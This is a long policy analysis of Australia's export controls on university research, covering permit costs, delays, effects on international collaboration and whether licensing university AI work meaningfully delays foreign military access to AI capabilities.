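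This system's weakness is that it starts with permit holders, who already know the law. A laboratory that has never heard of export controls will not receive a checklist. Even among permit holders, a few inspections reveal little. If holders had breached 2 per cent of the 578 permits issued under the Act in 2025–26, and DEC checked 30 of those permits at random, it would have a more than even chance of finding no breach (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Checking the riskiest holders improves the odds of finding one, provided that DEC knows who they are. An inventory would let DEC compare sensitive projects with permits and ask about those that have none.

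Universities also have few staff to check compliance. The Australasian Research Management Society told Tesch and Samuel that one or two full-time staff often handle export controls as well as sanctions, foreign interference, critical infrastructure and several other schemes. DEC has offered exporters an AI chat tool that uses public guidance to answer questions, but the department accepts no responsibility for its answers.

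Some companies and universities wanted a compulsory standard defining adequate compliance. Thom found little support for this in roundtable discussions and thought a voluntary standard would work just as well. In October 2025 DEC also declined to develop a certifiable standard, arguing that every permit is different and that universities and companies have different obligations. This is a fair objection to a single standard for everyone, but not to one for universities, which have much in common.

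### Punishment

American enforcement is much more visible than Australia's. Industry representatives told Thom that large, public penalties had made companies learn the American rules. Thom's review gave examples such as the $1.19 billion penalty against the Chinese company ZTE in 2017 and BAE Systems' $400 million fine in 2010. The representatives' account of what gets a company's attention is plausible, but it does not show that the penalties stopped technology from leaking.

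The best-known campus case is that of John Reece Roth, the retired professor whose four-year sentence came up in the first section. Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control drones in flight with devices that use electrically charged gas instead of moving flaps. The American rules on military items covered the work. Roth still gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data, and he took controlled files on a trip to China in 2006. A university export control officer had warned him that the rules applied.

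In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 violations of the Arms Export Control Act. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. It held that prosecutors had to prove that Roth knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that Roth knew the data were on the military control list. A researcher who honestly does not realise that the law applies therefore has a defence in such a case, unless they ignored a warning.

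Roth's case was unusual because the research was for a weapon, the funder had restricted it, and the professor had received a clear warning. Few university AI projects have all three features. The ordinary American case is more like that of Princeton University, which paid $54,000 in 2021 to settle 37 alleged violations after reporting that it had sent strains of animal pathogens to foreign laboratories without licences. Penalties of that size encourage universities to look for mistakes that researchers might hide if they faced prison.

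There appears to be no public record of an Australian university or academic being prosecuted under the Defence Trade Controls Act. Tesch and Samuel had seen no sign of serious breaches by the end of 2023, and the penalties under section 10A are recent enough that a case could still be at an early stage. But breaches could also have gone undetected if nobody with the power to investigate was looking for them. The absence of prosecutions leaves universities without a court ruling on disputed questions, such as whether a company's veto over publication ends the research exemption.

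## Measuring the harm to open science

A researcher who can't tell whether a project is exempt from export controls may drop it without asking anyone, and that decision won't appear in permit statistics. Compliance work and permit delays are easier to measure, because a university can log the hours its staff spend and the weeks its projects wait. Lost collaborations, lost hires and career changes are harder to measure, because that requires estimating what would have happened without the law.

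Forecasts of harm are a poor substitute for measuring it. People who expected the 2012 law to do great harm later saw little, but by then Parliament had narrowed the law. Before the 2024 amendments, the University of Sydney (2023) warned of "significant consequences" for universities if the government kept the old research exemption. The government replaced the exemption, so the warning can't be used to judge the law that Parliament passed.

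### Staff time

According to the Australian National University, an applicant there first sends the recipient's details to the Research Compliance Office, which enters them in the Defence Export Controls portal and may look into the recipient. A useful log would cover all these steps and include projects that turn out to need no permit, since staff have to check those too.

The Australian Department of Defence estimated in *Strengthening Australia's Export Control Framework* (2023) that complying with the new law would cost companies and universities together A$1.9 million in the first year and A$4.1 million over ten years, after discounting. The department assumed about 150 permit applications a year for supplies to foreign people inside Australia. It got this number by dividing the 2,200 deemed export applications that American officials receive each year by 15, the ratio of the two economies'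 sizes. It then multiplied the hours of work by A$79.63, an average hourly wage with overheads.

In 2015 the department had estimated the yearly cost of the whole Act to universities and research bodies alone at A$10.7 million to A$14.8 million. The estimates differ so much mainly because the 2015 figure included the staff a university employs to understand the control list, while the 2023 figure covers the hours spent assessing projects, applying for permits and monitoring them afterwards. The department did not price new systems or training, because universities had told it they already had suitable ones.

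A small addition would change the result. If each of Australia's 44 universities assigned one employee half-time to the new offences, or about 900 hours a year, the cost would be

44 × 900 × A$79.63 ≈ A$3.2 million a year.

That is more than the department expected the whole economy to spend in the first year. The number of applications is also uncertain, because dividing the American figure by 15 assumes that Australian laboratories share listed technology with foreign colleagues at the same rate as American ones.

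No Australian university seems to have published what the new offences have cost it. In *Go8 submission to Senate Inquiry into Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2023* (2024), the Group of Eight asked the government to publish the actual burden beside its estimate when it reviews the law. Until then, DEC could publish a separate count of section 10A permits, which would show whether the estimate of 150 was close.

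### Delay

DEC's standards of 15 and 35 working days amount to three and seven weeks. Suppose a Malaysian student comes to an Australian laboratory for a 12-week project on listed sensor software, and a company's secrecy terms take the work outside the research exemption. Malaysia is not on the Foreign Country List, so the university needs a permit. The table shows how much of the project, and how much of a three-year (156-week) doctorate, a student would lose if all work stopped during the wait.

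| Wait | Weeks | Share of a 12-week project | Share of a three-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One routine application | 3 | 25% | 2% |
| One sensitive application | 7 | 58% | 4% |
| Three sensitive applications, a year apart | 21 | Longer than the project | 13% |

A student visiting for 12 weeks has little else to do while waiting for a licence, so nearly all of the waiting time is lost. A supervisor who expects a seven-week wait will probably choose another student, and records of processing times would not include that lost hire.

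Waiting once for a licence may do a doctoral student almost no harm, because the student can read, take courses or work on unlisted parts of the project in the meantime. The university can also apply as soon as it makes the offer, while the student is waiting for a visa. Repeated applications do more damage, for example if the student finds a new foreign partner each year whom the existing licence doesn't cover.

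A foreign researcher's visa may well take longer than the export permit. Times Higher Education's *‘Sadness and frustration’ as Australia puts student visas on ice* (2026) reports doctoral students' complaints of long, unexplained delays. According to *Understanding Australia-China research mobility* in Pearls and Irritations, the Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney surveyed 371 Chinese nationals who had sought research-related visas. Laurenceson and Sun (2026) read the findings as a sign that more Chinese scholars face extended security checks, and that some withdraw and go elsewhere. A study of permit delays would have to record visa delays separately, or they would be counted as effects of export law.

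### Collaborations and hires that do not happen

A collaboration that never starts leaves no paper or contract behind. Researchers therefore count joint grants and co-authored papers and look for a fall.

In Australia, the fall is clearest in grants. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, Australian Research Council funding for projects with partners in China dropped from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Section 10A began only in September 2024, so it explains almost none of this drop. The decline is also specific to partners in China. An earlier analysis, covered in Times Higher Education's *Australian research collaboration with China in freefall*, found a moderate increase in grants to researchers of Chinese heritage working in Australia.

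Laurenceson and Sun think many researchers gave up on Chinese partners because the rules were unclear and the paperwork was heavy. That is plausible, but the grant figures would look much the same if the funder had become more cautious or if the pandemic had broken up research teams.

Joint papers increased in education, a less sensitive field. The Lowy Institute's *How scrutiny is impacting Australia-China educational research* reports that the number of education articles with authors in both countries rose from 33 in 2015 to more than 100 in 2022, and reached its highest level in 2024. Research on teaching seldom involves listed technology, so the increase suggests that political tension alone did not stop Australian and Chinese academics from working together. But papers appear long after the work begins, and the report notes that co-authorship data miss abandoned projects.

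The most visible recent example of hires that did not happen comes from sanctions, not export controls. In August 2026 several Australian universities paused doctoral applications from Iran after the government sent them warning letters, Times Higher Education reported in *PhDs in limbo amid vague national security warnings* (2026). The universities said the government had not made clear whether it was banning students from sanctioned countries. A university that is unsure how section 10A applies could react the same way and never apply for a permit.

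There is little evidence that export law has already made researchers pull back. The Group of Eight told the Senate in 2024 that some researchers, for example in cryptography, might be considering it because they could not know whether a security restriction would apply to their results. The group called this evidence anecdotal, and was lobbying for a wider exemption at the time.

Lloyd-Jones and Manwaring (2026), in *Collaboration in the Australian Quantum Ecosystem*, examined 15 organisations that had made submissions both on the defence trade law and to a national review of research and development. They concluded that the effect of export controls on collaboration in Australia still needs study. A survey could begin by asking the heads of laboratories that hold listed technology about their last few vacancies and proposed partnerships. These questions would be more reliable than asking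 people whether they feel discouraged, though supervisors may not admit to having passed over an applicant because of citizenship.

### Researchers who leave or change subject

The best data come from the United States, where the government put pressure on an identifiable group at a known time. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against espionage and the theft of technology. In 2018 NIH also began investigating hundreds of scientists, mostly for failing to disclose foreign support. These investigations show how scientists react when working with a particular country becomes risky, although they were not enforcement of export controls.

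Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. They measured how the gap between the groups changed after 2018. Scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2 per cent fewer papers than the comparison would predict, and their papers received about 10 per cent fewer citations. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

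By July 2021 the known NIH cases involved 214 scientists, far too few to account for a drop of that size, so most of it must have come from scientists who weren't investigated. Jia and colleagues also found that the effect was no different at universities where the press had reported investigations than elsewhere. In 12 interviews, scientists said they were reluctant to start projects with Chinese institutions and had lost access to students, laboratories and equipment there. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years. The study can't show whether citations fell because the work got worse or because other scientists became less willing to cite it.

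*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 who had worked only with other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese colleagues received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the comparison group and moved further from their earlier topics. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of them were still publishing, against 95 per cent of the comparison group. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the group with Chinese colleagues but 64 per cent of those in that group who stopped publishing.

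Scientists who changed topic lost less funding than those who stayed, but their papers tended to be cited less. Changing topic did not protect scientists in high-risk fields such as nanotechnology, sensors and digital hardware. Li and colleagues defined these fields by how many scientists had stopped publishing, so they partly selected the fields where careers had gone worst. The funding data do not show whether agencies rejected these scientists' applications or the scientists stopped applying.

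In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey of scientists of Chinese origin in the United States, a majority felt a chilling effect. Some considered avoiding federal grant applications, especially those in engineering and computer science, and some considered leaving the country, especially junior faculty and holders of federal awards.

The survey probably overstates departures, because considering a move is much easier than making one. The publication data may understate them, because Li and colleagues counted only people who published nothing for three years. That count would miss a computer scientist who moved from Illinois to Beijing and kept writing papers. Jia and colleagues looked at the addresses on papers and found suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese co-authors had become more likely to leave, but few did.

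### Law or political tension

The American studies measure the combined effect of investigations, prosecutions, visa problems, press coverage and fear. Comparing two groups removes the effect of anything that affected all scientists equally, but not of events that mainly affected people who worked with China, such as the closure of China's borders during the pandemic. Jia and colleagues found larger declines in fields that depended more on NIH money. This is decent evidence that the investigations contributed, but it doesn't show what an export control would have done.

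American trade lists come closer to a test of export controls. In April 2019 the Commerce Department put Renmin and Tongji universities on its Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy officials could not verify and makes exports to them harder. *The U.S. Recently Erected a New Hurdle to U.S.-China Academic Cooperation* (ChinaFile, 2019), an opinion piece by the law professor Julian Ku written within months of the listing, predicted slow and subtle effects as American universities began to hesitate.

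Researchers could test the prediction by comparing American co-authorship before and after the 2019 listing at Tongji and at a similar Chinese university that was not listed. Both universities faced the same political tension, so a larger fall at Tongji would suggest that the listing contributed. The comparison would be imperfect because officials may list universities that partners are already leaving, and a listing may also frighten people away from unlisted universities.

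Section 10A allows a cleaner test, because it exempts some countries friendly to Australia but not others. Suppose that after September 2024 laboratories with listed technology began to hire fewer Singaporeans, who need a permit, but not fewer Indians, who do not. If hiring at other laboratories did not change, the law would be the likely cause. But if the department is right that the section produces about 150 applications a year, it may deter only a few dozen people. That is too few to show up in national enrolment figures, so researchers would need records from individual laboratories.

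A simple comparison of Australian research before and after 2024 would be misleading, because too much else changed:

- In May 2026 the education minister used a security power to stop 13 Australian Research Council grants, according to Laurenceson and Sun.
- In August 2026 Parliament amended the law on foreign arrangements, and the Lowy Institute reports that universities must now assess research projects involving foreign entities against the national interest.
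- By September 2026 the government had ended two collaborations with Chinese institutions, including one between the Australian National University and Shandong University, as reported by Pearlman (2026), in *Australia’s scrapping of university deals with China prompts security debate*.

The starting date is also unclear, because the penalties took effect six months after the offences. Science|Business' *Australia revises export law that could have hit global research collaboration* (2024) reported that existing research would also stay under the old rules for a year.

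### Whether controls protect collaboration

Supporters of the 2024 law argue that it increases collaboration, because countries share sensitive technology only with partners who will protect it. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, they said the reforms would relieve universities of some regulation while "unlocking defence trade, innovation and collaboration".

Without Australia's new controls, Australian laboratories that work with American military technology would still need American licences. From late 2022, the Australian Department of Defence tried to persuade American officials that Australia's existing laws and screening were good enough for a trade exemption. The Americans refused, and granted the exemption only after Australia had changed its law.

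It is much less clear whether researchers now share more. The department estimated the reform's net benefit at A$614 million over ten years. It attributed A$637 million, more than the whole net benefit, to shorter waits for American goods. It calculated this by multiplying the value of the goods by the waiting time and the interest rate that suppliers pay. It expected research to benefit too but gave no figure.

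More than two years after the AUKUS exemption began, nobody appears to have published a count of the research it has made possible. Times Higher Education's *Nuclear submarine pact ‘distorting’ Australian HE towards defence* (2026) reported testimony to an inquiry that the submarine deal was "subordinating" university activities to "military and industrial objectives". If the witnesses are right, AUKUS has drawn universities into more defence work, which would somewhat support the argument about trust, although the witnesses considered it a harm.

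Australian academics have come under American pressure even though the two governments trust each other. Research Live's *Australian government urged to intervene over US survey of Australian researchers* describes the reaction to one such survey, which also led the Group of Eight to raise concerns. Australian researchers who depend on American funding may also have to follow American rules on Chinese partners, including the NSF ban announced in July 2026.

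Those rules could harm Australia more than the exemption benefits it. Laurenceson and Sun report that 52 per cent of Australia's most-cited papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics since 2020 had a co-author in China, three times the share with a co-author in the United States. They put defence-related work at only 1.8 per cent of university research spending. The citation figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since a Chinese co-author was not necessarily the reason a paper was well cited, and few of these papers would have involved listed technology.

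By some measures, the AUKUS countries are also a small part of Australia's research network. Universities Australia (2024) recorded 5,281 partnerships in 124 countries in 2020, with the United States fourth and Britain seventh. The Group of Eight counts joint publications instead, and ranks the United States and Britain ahead of China, which is third. But 37 per cent of the Group's 30,000 research students came from abroad, and only about a tenth of those foreign students came from countries then on the Foreign Country List. The government has since added India and South Korea to the list, so the share is now higher.

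The trusted-partner argument therefore holds for defence laboratories, which needed American licences and now mostly do not, but not for open science, most of which American rules already exempted. DEC could help to settle how much the defence laboratories gained by publishing how many transfers come from universities each year and how many go to new partners. It could count these from the notifications it already receives under the AUKUS exemption.

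## How far controls on universities could slow the spread of AI capabilities

Controls on university research take staff time, delay projects and probably discourage some foreign partners. A government can justify these burdens only if the controls keep a dangerous AI capability away from somebody for a useful length of time. Whether they do depends on how much AI development takes place at universities, and on how soon a foreign army or armed group could get the same capability elsewhere.

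### What universities contribute to AI

Companies make nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, while universities made one alone and five jointly with companies. The list is hand-picked and incomplete, but no reasonable selection would reverse that ratio. A few universities play a larger part through joint work. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four of the models, as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek made.

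Companies also have far more computing power than universities. The Stanford survey estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100s. The British academic supercomputer Isambard-AI has about 0.03 per cent of that, but it could still train a respectable model. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026. Isambard-AI could perform that many in a month at 40 per cent of full speed. By a much less certain estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-5 required over ten times as many, which would occupy the machine for almost a year. An academic consortium could therefore have enough hardware to train something like Kimi K2.5, but a developer also needs many trial runs, and few academic groups ever get a whole supercomputer for a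 month.

Universities still publish most AI research. They produced 68 per cent of the 2024 AI papers whose authors' employers are known, while companies produced 11 per cent. Companies had 19 of the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. Companies have also become more secretive about how they train models. Of 95 notable models, 80 were released without training code and only four with fully open code. The most valuable secrets about training are therefore increasingly held in companies, where controls on universities have no effect.

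The Stanford list covers specialised models poorly, because a narrow model can help an army without being notable. Universities matter more for these models; they helped to build Evo 2, for example. In cyber security, universities build much of the material that people and models practise on. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, took 285 difficult hacking tasks for its evaluations from a training platform built at Arizona State University. Universities also train many of the people AI companies later hire.

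### Papers written with Chinese defence laboratories

American investigators have mostly looked for leakage by counting papers. Republican staff working on the House Select Committee on the CCP's *CCP on the Quad* (2024) found more than 8,800 papers, published over about a decade, that credited Pentagon money and had a co-author at a Chinese institution. More than 2,000 of these had a co-author from what the staff call China's defence research and industrial base.

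A year later the same committee repeated the count for June 2023 to June 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* reports about 1,400 papers with a Chinese co-author, just over 700 of which had a defence-linked partner. The press release, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), rounds the second figure up to about 800. Papers with any Chinese co-author fell from roughly 880 a year in the first count to 700 in the second, so such work may already have been declining before the newest restrictions.

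In *Containment Breach*, its report on research funded by the Energy Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP defines "defence-linked" broadly. The term covers the Chinese army's own institutes, the state arms companies, the seven universities closest to the defence industry, and the roughly 60 universities that a Chinese defence agency helps to supervise, including Tsinghua and Peking University. A Pentagon-funded paper on medical imaging would count as defence-linked if one author worked at Peking University. Some of the partners are much more worrying. AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* notes that many were institutes the US government had blacklisted for working with the Chinese military.

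In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) counted only papers written with 45 laboratories that the Chinese government officially designates as defence laboratories. American institutions co-wrote nearly 1,800 such papers from January 2019 to July 2025, and 313 of them acknowledged federal funding. Stoff had earlier used a broader definition, which covered any Chinese institution that was affiliated with the military or supported defence research, and counted about 27,000 American papers over almost the same period, roughly fifteen times as many.

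About a third of the 1,800 papers involved three laboratories that study materials for military aircraft and spacecraft. The rest cover subjects including AI. Stoff and colleagues also estimate that at least $943.5 million in federal money supported the research, but that figure covers the American side's grants and contracts and doesn't show how much paid for joint work.

COGR, the association of research universities, objects that a joint paper doesn't show how deep a collaboration was, or whether there was a meaningful one at all. It also objects that authors list their employer at publication, which may not be where they did the work. Stoff and colleagues concede both limits. They also found that most of the 45 laboratories leave the word "defence" out of their English names, though a basic internet search would have identified many of them. The counts aren't fully independent, because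 Stoff and colleagues used the Dimensions database, from which Digital Science (2025) also supplied data for a committee report.

Paper counts can also miss a lot. *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes published papers as only "a sliver" of the Pentagon's research. A professor who advised a Chinese laboratory for years without publishing would not appear in any of these totals.

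House staff also examined joint institutes, which American and Chinese universities run together in China. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025), the staff identified the 21 riskiest and opened inquiries into nine. Eight of those institutes then closed, including those of Berkeley, Georgia Tech and the University of Michigan, while Duke University's stayed open. The staff also found nearly 150 other partnerships with institutions linked to China's military. Chinese money paid for much of this collaboration. Georgia Tech put $28,000 into an institute that received more than $8.5 million in start-up funds.

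Most of the universities under inquiry responded by withdrawing from their institutes in China. Berkeley told the committee that it had "started the process of relinquishing all ownership" of its institute. Others, according to the committee, defend their institutes by pointing out that few of the Chinese students ever come to an American campus. The committee answers that the danger is the teaching in China, where American experts teach large classes under Chinese law. I think both sides are partly wrong. Undergraduate engineering courses mostly teach textbook knowledge, wherever they take place, and the bigger risk is the research that visiting professors do with their hosts. The closures don't prove that anything leaked, since a university under congressional investigation has other reasons to close a small programme abroad.

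There is less public evidence from Australia. Thom's public review doesn't report what foreign people learned in the classified cases, and the steering group's check of publications measured how much listed technology Australians published but didn't track who used it.

Nearly all the American evidence consists of published papers, and export licences generally don't apply to research meant for publication. Even perfect enforcement of the licensing rules would not have stopped most of these papers. Conditions on funding would have stopped more of them, which is why both the committee and Stoff and colleagues want Congress to pass the SAFE Research Act. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* describes a Pentagon memo of December 2025 that sets up something like an inventory, a shared repository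 of risk reviews for the basic research the department funds.

### The fastest route

A count of joint papers can't measure how much sooner collaboration gave China a capability, because that depends on when China would have developed it alone. In a simple model, a capability reaches a recipient by the fastest available route.

Suppose that a foreign army could get a capability from a university in 6 months, or from independent work elsewhere in 8. The government introduces a licence that lengthens the university route to 18 months. The army used to wait 6 months and now waits 8. The licence has delayed it by 2 months, although it made the university route 12 months longer. In general,

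gain = min(L, I) − min(U, I),

where U is the time by the university route without a licence, L the time with one, and I the time by the fastest other route. The table keeps U at 6 months and L at 18.

| Situation | Fastest other route | Wait without licence | Wait with licence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download an equivalent model | 0 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many groups work on the problem | 8 months | 6 | 8 | 2 |
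| Few groups could solve it | 15 months | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| It depends on skill that one laboratory has | 36 months | 6 | 18 | 12 |

Nobody knows in advance how long independent work will take, and this changes the answer somewhat. Assume that each competent group elsewhere has the same chance of success every month and would need 24 months on average. With n such groups, the first success comes after m = 24/n months on average, and the average gain from the licence is

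m × (e^(−6/m) − e^(−18/m)).

The licence gains 7.4 months if one other group is working on the problem, 4.6 if there are two, 1.9 if there are four and 0.4 if there are eight. With four groups, the average wait is 6 months, the same as the university route. Comparing only these averages would give a gain of zero, but the licence still gains time because the other groups sometimes take longer than 6 months. The gain shrinks quickly as the number of groups grows, and machine learning has many competent groups.

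The model assumes that the licence holds. If the army finds a way around it half the time, the average gain halves too.

### How long the other routes take in 2026

The gap between the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and the best open models, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of I for general AI capabilities. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January, on an index that combines many tests. Its later figures for particular skills, summarised in *Open-weight models*, are somewhat larger, at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber security.

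*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares models on short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the simulated attacks.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, using results from 35 models in five fields. It used a statistical method from school examinations, in which a model's chance of success on a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, though it appeared only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report.

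| Comparison | Gap | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, combined index (Epoch AI) | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| Open and closed models, hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Open and closed models, cyber security index (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models (CAISI) | About 8 months | April 2026 |
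| Chinese and American models, combined index (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |

These rows overlap because the strongest open models of 2026 are mostly Chinese. The last row comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis, in which every model at the frontier since 2023 was American.

The true gap may be larger than the first row suggests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't train on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn four months into about eight, close to CAISI's result, which also uses private tests. The gaps are also counted from the day a company releases a model, and the company may have had the ability for some time before that.

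In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 seemed to overturn these estimates. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that it had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model until June, in a popular ranking of chatbots. A week later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on hacking, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. Both results can be right, since a model can please people in conversation and still be poor at hacking, but the hacking test is the better guide to military usefulness.

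There is also some evidence on how fast others copy a method when its inventor keeps it secret. Epoch AI dates the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview without explaining its training method. Less than five months later, by the end of January 2025, DeepSeek had released R1, an open model that rivalled o1. This one case proves little, though, because people hear more about fast copies than slow ones, and DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea.

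These figures suggest that I is between four and eight months for a general capability. With the earlier numbers for the university route, a licence would delay the spread by zero to two months. The figures probably reflect shortages of chips as well as ideas. If Chinese developers lag mainly because they have fewer chips, licensing university research would not lengthen the lag.

### A general training method

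A university discovery that halved the training a language model needs to reach a given performance would be valuable. OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

The group will almost certainly want to publish, and publication puts the method outside most licensing rules. Even if the government could make the group wait, companies would probably find an equivalent method within months, as happened with reasoning models. Some companies may already have one and be keeping it secret.

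A licence would therefore do very little here to slow the spread of AI capabilities, and it would burden thousands of ordinary projects. An inventory would do little more than record that the project exists. The exception is a method that a university develops under contract and the sponsor keeps secret, but the sponsor is then mainly responsible for protecting it. A government that wants to keep the method from spreading has to deal with the company, as the American government did with Anthropic in June 2026.

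### A specialised model with weapons uses

The gaps in the table do not cover models that fly drones through heavy radio jamming. Training such a model requires recordings from test flights under jamming, which few civilian laboratories have. General language models do not learn this skill from text on the internet.

Suppose the group could hand the model to a foreign partner in 3 months, plans to post the weights publicly in month 4, and the next competent group would need 15 months to match it. If the government refuses a licence for the partner but leaves publication alone, the partner downloads the model in month 4, so the refusal delays access by one month. If the group also agrees to keep the weights private, the partner has to wait 15 months, a delay of 12 months.

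So the decision about publication matters much more than the licence. An inventory helps by bringing the project to somebody's attention before the group decides whether to publish. Officials or colleagues could then ask whether a public model can already do the same thing, and the group might publish its method but hold back the weights and the flight data. Once it has agreed to hold them back, a licence can control who receives them. A large majority of such groups would never have sent them to a foreign army, but even a friendly partner's copy can be stolen.

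In cyber security the same approach would gain less time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a general model that anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. A university's specialised hacking model would have to be well ahead of such models to be worth controlling, and on current trends its lead would last six or seven months. An inventory might help more than a licence, since the government could use those months to warn the makers of vulnerable software.

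University robotics also produces many cases that are hard to classify. *Ivy League Elite Quietly Collaborated With China's Top Defense Universities*, an article on the conservative news site The Daily Wire, cites a 2023 paper on soft robots for deep-sea exploration that a Harvard-affiliated researcher wrote with a scientist at Beihang University. The US government has restricted exports to Beihang since 2001. The robots are civilian, and the paper is public. Whether the collaboration gave Beihang anything beyond the paper depends on how closely the two researchers worked together, which nobody can tell from the author list.

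### A doctoral student's know-how

A student who spends four years in a good laboratory learns many skills that aren't in any paper. The Fuchs case suggests that such skills spread slowly.

A Chinese student whom Sydney turns away can still learn most of the same skills elsewhere, including how to run large training jobs, in Beijing, Singapore or Toronto. China produced 30 notable models in 2025. It also had a part in 41 of the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2024, while the United States had a part in 46. Turning the student away therefore delays the spread of these skills by almost no time, and the Australian laboratory loses a student. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, the country with the most AI researchers, has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. It doesn't say how much of the fall comes from government restrictions.

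The answer changes if the student works on the drone model. Then the skill is narrow, few laboratories can teach it, and the student could save a foreign programme a year or more of work just by knowing what failed. Under section 10A a licence can cover the listed technology that a supervisor passes on, but officials cannot take that knowledge back once the student has it, so they have to decide before the student joins. An inventory helps them do so for a few projects, and the university can use it to identify whom to remind of the law when they leave. For the rest of machine learning, neither licences nor an inventory would achieve enough to justify the effort.

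How much a government gains also depends on who it wants to slow. China has its own laboratories, chips and companies, so it can nearly always get a capability another way soon. A small state's weapons programme, or an armed group, might have no competent researchers of its own and depend heavily on one trained person. It can download a general model as easily as anyone, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. But it couldn't easily replace an expert who knows how to adapt such a model to a particular missile or microbe. Controls on teaching and specialised work probably slow these recipients more than they slow China, although nearly all the American investigations concern China.

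### Whether a short delay is worth having

Supporters of control can argue that even a few months' delay helps. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. This window was already short before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. If the window is six months, a government that added two would lengthen it by a third.

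Delaying the spread of a capability helps only if someone uses the time. For example, two extra months protect a software company's customers only if the company repairs a flaw and they install the repair. Delays also don't add up across capabilities unless each tool helps to build the next. An army that gets every new tool two months late stays two months behind, however many tools the controls cover. The two-month delay assumes controls on every university, in any country, that could have supplied the tool, and no single government can impose those.

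The argument for control is stronger for direct work with military institutes, which universities can avoid. American institutions wrote about 270 papers a year with the 45 designated defence laboratories, a tiny part of American science, so a ban would sacrifice little research. A university could follow it by checking a partner's name, without judging whether an algorithm is dangerous. A ban would also limit the sharing of practice and advice that publication doesn't give away. Stoff and colleagues ask what a government would restrict if not this, and their question is hard to answer. The ban would need a current list of all the names the laboratories use, in English and Chinese, and Stoff and colleagues have compiled one. However, the ban would be a condition on funding or partners, not an export licence for AI.

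Opponents reply that most knowledge about AI is already public or held by companies. The evidence for this is strong. Companies make nearly all the notable models and seldom release their training code, while universities mainly produce papers that anyone can read. Requiring licences for ordinary university AI research would therefore restrict the sector that holds the fewest secrets. China also publishes more AI papers than any other country, so American and Australian researchers who stop working with Chinese colleagues lose access to those colleagues' ideas as well as withholding their own.

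This reply doesn't cover exceptions such as the drone model, which isn't public and which no company may have. Neither the share of notable models nor the number of papers measures how many such projects exist. If each Australian university had two, as in the earlier example, a government could plausibly delay a foreign programme by a year on some of them, but it would cause no delay on almost everything else. I expect licensing all university AI research would cause an average delay of a few weeks at most, and the delay from licensing the few unpublished, specialised projects would be many times longer.
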